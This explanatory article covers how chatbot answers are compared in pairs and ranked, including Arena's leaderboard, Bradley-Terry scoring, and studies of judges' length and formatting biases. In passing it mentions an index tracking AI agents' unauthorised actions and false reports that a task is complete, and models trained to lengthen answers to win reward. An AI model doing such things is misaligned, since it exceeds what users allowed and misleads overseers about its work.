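# Comparing language-model answers side by side: how length, polish and a unified voice sway raters, and how evaluators correct for it

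## How two answers are compared and turned into a ranking

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator gives the same prompt to two language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asks a rater which answer is better. The rater may be a person or another language model. A single vote carries very little information, but a statistician can use thousands of them to place every model on one scale and publish a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for comparing answers this way: people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the answers.

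Raters see the whole answer, including its length, layout and tone. The main dispute about these rankings is how much those features sway votes, and how much they should.

### From a prompt to a vote

The best-known public example is Arena, a website where anyone can compare two models. A user enters a question, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes four voting choices: A, B, "tie" and "both are bad". Users who cannot decide may keep chatting until they prefer one model. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, it counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous. It then draws two new models for the next round.

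Other evaluators give raters more options. NVIDIA, for example, lets its annotators choose among five grades from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", mark both answers as bad, or skip the comparison.

University researchers started the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. The first leaderboard ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The site also ranks models for images, video and code. In June 2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes across the site and 10 million monthly visitors.

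Arena is now also a business, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Some of its customers are the laboratories it ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the platform. Arena's current rules, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a developer to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. If one of them is then released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the leaderboard.

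### Who votes, and what they can check

Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, which is an advantage because they know best what they needed the answer for. A user who asked for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works. But most users have no reason to spend the time it takes to check facts.

Chiang and colleagues tested how reliable voters' judgments are. They took a random 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had Berkeley graduate students judge them again as experts. The experts did not know which model wrote which answer. They checked claims with a search engine and needed three to five minutes per pair. They agreed with the original voter 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that voters and experts disagreed mostly because the voters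 made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Careful checking also widened the stronger model's lead. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, while the two experts did so in 89.4% and 86.9%.

Evaluators recruit paid crowd workers through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge answers to prompts that other people wrote. An evaluator can give these workers written instructions and have several of them judge the same pair, which is difficult with volunteers who bring their own questions. But crowd workers have to guess what the asker wanted. Those paid per item also have an incentive to rush, and those without training in the subject can catch only the errors a general reader would.

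Domain experts can catch the others. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys compare answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. An attorney can tell whether an argument would stand up, which a layperson usually can't. But experts are scarce and expensive. The study valued the attorneys' time at about $48,500 for 1,530 comparisons and a similar number of scores. Expertise isn't a complete safeguard either, since Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree closely because they have all responded to the same surface cues.

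Model judges are language models used as raters. They can read two long answers in seconds and are cheap enough to judge every pair in a test set. How much they can verify depends on what they know and on whether the evaluator gives them tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. In early 2024, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the Berkeley experts on 76% to 81% of pairs, about as often as the voters did. Judges have since taken on more specific work. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one that examines each command an AI agent ran and decides whether a failure was the agent's own mistake. Like crowd workers, model judges rate answers to someone else's question, so they have to infer the asker's purpose from the prompt.

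### From votes to strengths

The simplest summary of many votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win, with a tie usually counting as half a win. In an example with three imaginary models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, raters compare Ash with Birch 300 times and cast 180 votes for Ash, 80 for Birch and 40 for a tie. Ash's win rate is (180 + 20) / 300, or 66.7%. If the evaluator drops the ties, as Zheng and colleagues did in their first tables, the same votes give 180 / 260, or 69.2%. Because the results differ, it helps to check which convention a published figure follows.

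A more serious weakness of win rates is that they depend on the strength of the opponent. Suppose Birch beats Cedar by the same margin, 200 to 100 after the ties are split. A fourth model, Dogwood, is then compared only with Cedar and also wins 200 of 300. Dogwood and Ash have the same win rate, even though Ash was compared with a stronger opponent.

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor a strength and predicting each vote from the difference. If Ash has strength *a* and Birch strength *b*, then

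P(Ash beats Birch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Two competitors of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning. If their strengths are *a* and *b*, the odds that the first wins are exp(*a* − *b*), so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Ash beats Birch at two to one, which makes *a* − *b* equal to ln 2, or 0.69. Birch also beats Cedar at two to one, so the model predicts that Ash would beat Cedar at four to one, or 80% of the time, although the two have never been compared. The model also correctly rates Dogwood level with Birch.

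Real votes are never so tidy. Let Ash and Cedar now meet 300 times, with Ash winning 225, or 75%. No set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly, so the evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. If *h* is 1 when the first model wins and 0 when it loses, and *p* is the predicted probability of a win, the task is to minimise the sum of

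−[*h* ln *p* + (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*)]

over all votes. Setting the derivatives to zero leads to a condition that is easy to check by hand: each model's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Ash has 200 + 225 = 425. The strengths that satisfy the condition for all three models put Ash 0.604 above Birch and Birch 0.604 above Cedar.

| Pair | Wins for the first model, out of 300 | Observed share | Predicted share |
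|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 200 | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Birch and Cedar | 200 | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Ash and Cedar | 225 | 75.0% | 77.0% |

The compromise is small here, but it would be large if Cedar had beaten Ash two to one. Each model would then beat the next in a circle, which a single number per model cannot represent. All three would get the same strength, and the predicted share for every pair would be 50%.

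### Points on a chess scale

Only differences in strength matter in the formula, so the evaluator can choose the zero point and the unit. Most leaderboards present strengths on a scale like that of the Elo ratings chess federations use, where a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from Arena that uses 400 points, base 10 and a starting value of 1,000. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". In the example, a gap of 0.604 becomes 105 points, so if Cedar is set at 1,000, Birch has 1,105 and Ash 1,210.

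Arena first used the Elo procedure, which adjusts a player's rating slightly after every game, in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. Recent games therefore count more, which suits chess players because their skill changes over time. In December 2023, Arena switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the whole vote history at once, which gave much steadier ratings. It explained that the order of the games need not matter, because most language models stay fixed once released and the site has the full history of votes. Some pairs meet far more often than others, so Arena reweights the votes to keep its sampling choices from biasing the scores.

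In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. Under the plain formula, without the style terms Arena adds (known as style control), a seven-point gap means that raters would prefer the leader 51% of the time. It would take roughly 10,000 direct votes between the two for a 51% share to be two standard errors above 50%. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, was 222 points behind the leader, but under the same formula it would still win about 22 of every 100 comparisons between them.

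Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank to show this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

### Why comparisons and not marks out of ten

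Chiang and colleagues asked voters which of two answers was better instead of asking them to score each one. Two people can think equally well of an answer and still give it different scores, and with tens of thousands of voters, the researchers saw no practical way to hold everyone to a common rubric (a list of criteria for scoring a single answer). A harsh voter and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better.

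In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to build a scale using only choices between pairs. He noted that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always pick the same one, because the impression each sample makes fluctuates around a most common value. These fluctuations often reverse the order of two samples that are close in quality but rarely do so when the samples are far apart, so the proportion of choices that go one way can serve as a measure of distance. In the simplest version of the law, where every sample's impression fluctuates equally and independently, the distance is √2 times the normal deviate for that proportion. A two-to-one preference has a deviate of 0.43 and gives a distance of 0.61. The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way but uses a logistic curve instead of the normal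 one.

Thurstone also noticed that an observer in a generous mood will think better of both samples. Such a mood would raise a score, but its effect largely cancels out in a comparison. The 1927 paper did not test comparisons against absolute ratings, although later writers often credit Thurstone with finding that people are more reliable at comparing. In the more recent *JudgmentBench*, attorneys needed less than half as long for comparisons as for scoring against a rubric.

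Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that a table of preferences motivated the work. A good theory, he thought, should let someone erase some of the entries and reconstruct them from the rest. The Bradley-Terry model did this for Ash and Cedar by predicting their result before the two were compared directly. Reconstructing missing entries is still a fair test of any such scale.

A ranking built from comparisons measures models only relative to one another. A model can win every vote against poor opponents and still be poor, so a score of 1,500 doesn't mean its answers are good. Raters can flag some of these cases with the "both are bad" button.

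### Preference and substance

Thurstone first required specifying what the observer should judge, such as weight, greyness or excellence of handwriting. Public leaderboards are less specific. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide "which answer best fits your needs", and each voter decides what that means. Thurstone was also willing to pool a group's judgements only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". We can't assume this of millions of anonymous voters.

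So a vote records an overall preference. Many people who consult a ranking care more narrowly about substance, meaning whether the answers are correct, relevant and complete. A clinic choosing a model to summarise drug guidelines wants to know which one gets the doses right. The fact-checking experts at Berkeley sided with ordinary voters about three times in four, so preference and substance overlap a good deal, but votes alone don't show how much of a preference is due to substance. Suppose Ash and Birch are equally accurate, and two raters in three prefer Ash for its warmer tone. Ash will then stand 120 points above Birch. The votes and the points could be exactly the same if the two models matched in tone and Ash were more accurate.

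Overall preference may still be the right measure for someone choosing a model for everyday chat, since a clear answer is worth more to its reader than a muddled one with the same facts. It is not enough for other purposes, and Arena itself has added leaderboards that measure more than preference. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks. Its rankings depend partly on what happens in the session, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to try again. The Alignment Index followed in October and tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

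## How a rater's bias is measured

To call a preference a bias, an evaluator needs some standard for what the rater should have chosen. Without one, the evaluator can't tell whether the warmer tone that won votes for Ash misled those raters or helped them. Researchers check whether a verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed (invariance), whether it matches human votes, and whether it matches a known right answer. The same rater can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

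### Invariance

In an invariance test, the evaluator makes a change that cannot affect quality, such as swapping the positions of the two answers, and checks whether the rater's verdict stays the same. The evaluator doesn't need to know which answer is better, so the test works for poems as well as for arithmetic.

But a rater that votes "tie" every time would pass a test made up only of harmless edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore added small edits that should change the verdict, such as widening a claim to a larger population or deleting a "may". They set each of seven model judges to keep its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes both kinds of test.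 Some change only layout, wording or length, while another rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric and the judge should reverse its decision.

Invariance also depends on the edit being harmless, which is hardest to guarantee for length. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators whether each edit made a sentence claim more than its evidence supported. The annotators agreed about every layout change, but their average agreement was only 69% for edits that padded a sentence and 40% for edits that elaborated on it, so the researchers dropped both kinds. Some of the padding added claims, with phrases like "as is well known". Filtering out those phrases didn't end the disagreement, because one annotator still thought that naming a thing more precisely changed the claim.

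### Human votes

A model judge usually stands in for people, so it makes sense to compare its verdicts with theirs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this with pairs in which one version exaggerated a single feature, such as length or jargon. For pair *i*, let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version and 0 if not, and let *h*ᵢ be the same for the majority of three people. Over *N* pairs,

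skew = (1/*N*) Σ *m*ᵢ

miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|

Skew is how often the model favours the version with a given feature, such as greater length, and miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with people. Both measures are necessary because a model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them. If the model and the people each favour the wordier version on half the pairs, but on opposite halves, their skews match and the miscalibration is 100%.

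The models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, which is a poor result if raters should ignore format. But people liked the lists too, so reward models, which developers train to score answers, had their lowest miscalibration on this feature, at around 15%, compared with above 50% on vague answers. Whether the preference for lists is a bias depends on whether we expect raters to ignore format or to match human preferences.

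Comparing a rater with human votes can miss a bias that people share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves and found that the workers had missed errors, more of them in the assertive answers. A judge trained to match those workers would learn to overrate the accuracy of assertive answers.

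The same problem may affect MT-Bench, a public collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, and these matched 67.4% of the votes. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this agreement came from a preference for length itself.

### Known right answers

The remaining option is to use questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this and presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown (a simple markup for headings, bullets and bold text). Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or markdown will score well when the right answer has the richer style and badly when the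 wrong one does. In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models did little or no better than random guessing when the wrong answer had the richer style.

A model judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it identifies the correct answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 model judges on several benchmarks and corrected their scores for chance agreement. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences as labels, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.

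Many prompts have no right answer to check against, and when both answers are correct, correctness doesn't settle which is easier to follow. Correctness labels can also introduce a bias. RewardBench, another widely used test set, restricts the length of its correct answers so that raters can't score well just by preferring longer ones. Chen and colleagues found that this restriction went too far, since always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs.

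### Controlled pairs and the signed score

Most direct measurements of bias use controlled pairs. The evaluator takes one answer, makes a second version that differs in a single feature, and shows both to the rater many times over with different questions. Since the content is the same, the fair verdict is a tie. A consistent lean towards one version must come from the feature. The usual summary is a signed score,

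*b* = P(prefers the target version) − P(prefers the other version)

which runs from −1 to +1. If the target is the longer version, a positive score means length bias and a negative one means a preference for brevity. When ties are impossible, *b* is twice the skew minus one, so a skew of 89.5% corresponds to +0.79.

Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs in which one version has padding. It votes for the padded version 30 times, votes for the short one 8 times, and calls 12 ties. Then *b* = 30/50 − 8/50 = +0.44. If each vote counts as +1, −1 or 0, *b* is the average vote, and the variance of a single vote is 38/50 − 0.44², or 0.566. The standard error is √(0.566/50), about 0.106, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.21. The true score could plausibly lie anywhere from +0.23 to +0.65, so the judge's bias toward padding could be mild or strong.

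This interval rests on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that bootstrap intervals, which resample the same data, also perform poorly. If we set the ties aside, we can calculate the probability exactly instead. A judge with no preference would split the 38 decided votes this unevenly only about once in 2,000 tries, so the direction of the bias isn't in much doubt.

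Judges with different voting patterns can get the same score. A judge that never calls a tie and splits its votes 36 to 14 also gets +0.44. One that tosses a coin on every pair gets about zero, even though it never returns the correct verdict, a tie. It's better to publish the number of votes for each side and the number of ties.

Making the pairs is harder than scoring them, because a language model told to change one feature tends to change others as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with film reviews. The researchers added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one example, a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for a bias against opening vowels. To correct for this, the researchers ask for a second rewrite that restores the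 vowel, then compare the two rewrites with each other. In the example, neither rewrite has typos and both score −5.6, so the false effect disappears. The correction works if the rewriter's unintended changes are similar in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs this way.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) rewrites answers to change their length and tone, and treats a shift in score as bias only after human raters have seen no measurable change in quality. *BabelJudge* (2026) lengthens an answer by repeating sentences already in it, which avoids the argument over whether padding is neutral. The longer version is strictly worse, so a judge that prefers it has made a mistake.

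### Five judges and 375 pairs

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used controlled pairs to measure several biases in the same judges. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the scores describe models that are now old. The 375 pairs were of five types:

- **Formatting:** 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, plus the same 50 in the opposite order.
- **Length:** 50 pairs of a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded one, averaging 178, which should add no new facts.
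- **Position:** 50 pairs of identical answers.
- **Truncation:** 25 pairs of a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.
- **Model origin:** 150 pairs of answers from different models, to test whether judges favour their own family.

These are the results with a plain prompt:

| Judge | Formatting score | Length score | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
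|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Every judge had a position score of at most 0.04. This is only partly reassuring, because two identical answers are about the easiest tie to judge. On the real pairs in MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the positions.

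The length scores count votes for the longer answer in each pair. An earlier version of the analysis counted votes by position instead, which gave misleading values because the longer answer came second in 16 of the 50 pairs. One summary claim in the paper is still that all five judges prefer the shorter answer, but the paper's table contradicts this.

The truncated pairs help distinguish a judge that ignores filler from one that simply prefers short answers, since either could have a low length score. Claude scored −0.12 on the padded pairs but chose the complete answer in all 25 truncated pairs, so it wasn't just rewarding brevity. The truncated pairs are much less informative about Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also score 100%. Their high scores are therefore not evidence that their preference for padding is about more than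 length, although Soumik treats them as such.

With 50 pairs, the uncertainty on a length score can reach ±0.28 if the judge calls few ties. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro differ reliably from zero even then, but Gemini Flash's may not. Claude's −0.12 would do so only if Claude had called a tie on about four pairs in five, so the data support "Claude showed no sign of length bias" better than "Claude prefers concise answers". There are even fewer truncated pairs, and a judge that is right on 25 out of 25 could have a true accuracy as low as 86%. The normal formula and the bootstrap are unsuitable for such small samples because both would put the uncertainty in this case at zero.

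### Is the taste for markdown a bias?

Headings and bullets might make an answer easier to read, in which case the judges' preference would be reasonable. Soumik and one volunteer tested this by choosing between the two versions in each of 30 formatting pairs, shown in random order. One picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. They agreed on 53% of pairs, barely above chance. Soumik excluded the votes of a third annotator, who clicked "Response 1" every time.

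On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties and chose prose only once.

The gap between judges and people is large, but it was measured with only two people. One of them knew the hypothesis, and random order can't hide which answer has bullet points. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements from paid raters on each of 100 pairs about list formatting, and found that people favoured lists about as often as reward models did. Lists aren't quite the same as markdown, but this larger sample makes it harder to conclude that readers don't share the judges' preference. Gemini Pro's formatting score also varied by topic. It was +1.00 for mathematics and +0.25 for creative writing, and Soumik accepts that structure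 may really help with technical answers.

### What the debiasing strategies gained

Soumik also compared nine ways of running the judges, including the plain prompt, a prompt to reason step by step before voting, and a prompt with a five-criterion rubric. The most successful, which Soumik calls the combined strategy, put the reasoning instruction and the rubric in one prompt, ran it with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

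The table compares the plain prompt with the combined strategy. The figures for agreement with people come from 400 MT-Bench pairs. Soumik used 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement on LLMBar | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |
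| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |

The gains in human agreement for Claude and Gemini Flash remain statistically significant after correcting for testing 20 comparisons at once. Llama's gain is significant only without the correction. Gemini Flash had the highest agreement of any judge, 71.0%, and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

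It is doubtful that much of this improvement comes from reduced bias. Length scores rose for four of the five judges, the same four whose agreement with people improved. The individual changes are noisy, but they don't support the idea that the strategy works by making judges ignore length. If the human raters in MT-Bench somewhat favored longer answers, a judge could come to agree with them more by favoring longer answers too.

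Ties also account for part of the gain. People called a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, while Llama called 14 with the plain prompt and 80 with the combined strategy. Calling more ties helps on MT-Bench but hurts on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. Claude's ties, however, fell from 98 to 50 as its agreement rose.

Step-by-step reasoning alone has the better record across measures. It raised Claude's agreement with people by 7.3 points and its LLMBar score by 13, and cut its formatting score from +0.68 to +0.49. The order swap alone lowered LLMBar agreement for all five judges.

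### Controlled pairs against real votes

A controlled pair, meaning two answers that differ in only one feature, can show that the feature sways a rater, but not how often it changes the result when real models are compared. Two models' answers rarely differ only in padding, and a rater that prefers padding when all else is equal may still notice when one answer is wrong.

The alternative is to study votes on real answers, where longer answers may also be better. An answer that covers more of the question tends to be longer and also tends to win, so thoroughness is a confounder, a factor that affects both length and the vote. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons, so people shared most of the judges' apparent preference for length. Regression on real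 votes can control for measured features, but not for unmeasured confounders.

Confounding can make a bias look larger than it is. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on several reward models, first by comparing the average scores of long and short answers and then with their double rewrites. The rewrites gave much smaller effects, and they suggest that length bias in reward models may be mostly an artefact of the simpler method. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same correction to other models and still found some length bias. Those models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, which corresponds to a signed score of about +0.20.

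Bias can also be hard to see in real votes. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict and got less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. The correlation was 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, although Soumik's padded pairs gave +0.40 and +0.44 for the same judges. A correlation across real pairs combines long answers that help with long answers that ramble, so a dislike of rambling could cancel out a preference for padding. Even so, values this close to zero are odd, because the judges agreed with the human votes on roughly 80% to 85% of untied pairs, and surface form alone predicts those votes well. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and one measure of length, and they warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared.

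## Length: when longer answers win and when shorter ones do

Most collections of votes show a correlation between length and verdict, though Norman and colleagues found almost none. When four model judges compared summaries for *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. A figure like this doesn't show whether raters reward the extra words or the information in them. Researchers have tried to separate the two since at least 2020 and still disagree about how much of the preference is length bias.

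### Early evidence from votes and from training

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and paid people to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. The models learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), because raters preferred them. To find out how much of the models' success was due to length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each vote from the source of each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate how raters would vote if both summaries were equally long.

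Adjusting for length lowered raters' preference for the models' summaries over the human ones by about 5 percentage points. Raters would still have preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues didn't call these 5 points a bias, because a summary that covers more of the post has to be longer, and they considered the right trade-off between coverage and brevity a matter of choice. They found a similar pattern in summaries of news articles, which people scored from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article averaged 6.23, while the news sites' own highlights averaged 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but the researchers estimated that they would still have scored 5.68 at the same length as the highlights.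 The difference in length therefore accounted for most of the lead, though part of that effect may have come from the longer summaries covering more.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) asked whether model judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. They first had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers in both orders. It almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in word count was large, but its choices depended more on the prompt when the difference was small.

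The longer posts may simply have been better, so Saito and colleagues turned to a public collection of human votes on conversations with an assistant. They measured

bias = P(judge disagrees with the person, if the person chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees with the person, if the person chose the longer answer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Both judges were much more likely to overrule a person who had chosen the shorter answer.

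Even an unbiased judge can get a nonzero score if the human votes contain mistakes. If the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the wrong answer in a random fifth of all pairs, they will choose the longer answer 560 times (80 by mistake) and the shorter one 440 times (120 by mistake). A judge that is always right would disagree with 14% of their votes for longer answers and 27% of their votes for shorter ones, for a bias score of 0.13. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 could therefore come from noise in the human votes.

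A preference for length matters more when developers train models on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on votes and then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues did this with a small Llama model on three sets of preferences: human votes on general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD).

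The researchers checked for improvements besides length by grouping the answers into 20-token length bands and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. They also ran training without the reward model, rewarding answers only for approaching a target length. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
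|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after standard training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within bands of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on the reward model. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may have been biased towards long answers, but such a bias doesn't seem to fully explain the result. On WebGPT, keeping the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than length-only training did (an average of 141 tokens, compared with 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Length-only training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The researchers suspect that this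 discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

### How far judges go beyond people

Mikhailov and colleagues have since compared twelve judges newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human annotators. For their benchmark, PRIMEAPE, the annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and voted separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did on the same pairs. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points.

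The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 points, and Llama 3.3 70B, at 9.9. It was 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5, 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for Qwen3-32B. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, chose the longer answer about 2 points less often than people. Those two and Llama 3.1 8B often failed to give a usable verdict, and excluding all three raises the average gap to 6.5 points.

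These results don't agree well with those from controlled pairs. In Soumik's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no sign of length bias. On real answers, Claude's length preference exceeded people's by more than Gemini's did.

Language made at least as much difference as the choice of judge. In the table, the last column leaves out the three unreliable judges.

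| Language | People chose the longer answer | Judges chose the longer answer | Gap for the nine other judges, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +9.7 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +10.8 |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +8.2 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | +0.5 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +5.2 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +10.7 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | +0.4 |

A single judge's preference for longer answers could also vary by language. In English, GPT-5 chose the longer answer 4.4 percentage points less often than people did, but in Spanish it did so 12.4 points more often.

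The choice of models, rather than the language, may explain these differences. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 298 words, while the other four models averaged between 120 and 207. If Hindi speakers thought GPT-4o-mini wrote the best Hindi, they would appear to strongly prefer longer answers, whether or not length mattered to them. The English answers also came mostly from older models than the answers in other languages did.

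When comparing overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often if the lengths differed by less than 25%. If one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

The pairs that people called ties are more revealing. When an annotator saw a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. It was almost the same for safety, 68.5%, where extra length has no obvious advantage except more room for a warning. The tied answers may not have been equally good, however, because Mikhailov and colleagues had only one annotator label each pair, and that person could have missed a difference that the judge detected.

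*AudioJudge* (2025) describes the same tendency in models that judge spoken answers. On pairs that people had rated as equal, every judge model preferred the longer recording. This barely changed the ranking of the systems being compared, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the preference didn't help any system in particular. It could matter much more on a leaderboard where one model usually gives longer answers than the others.

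### Separating information from length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length sways judges mainly because longer answers contain more information. They assume that the perceived quality *Q* of an answer *z* to an instruction *x* has two parts:

*Q*(*z* | *x*) ∝ *D*(*z* | *x*) + *H*(*z* | *x*)

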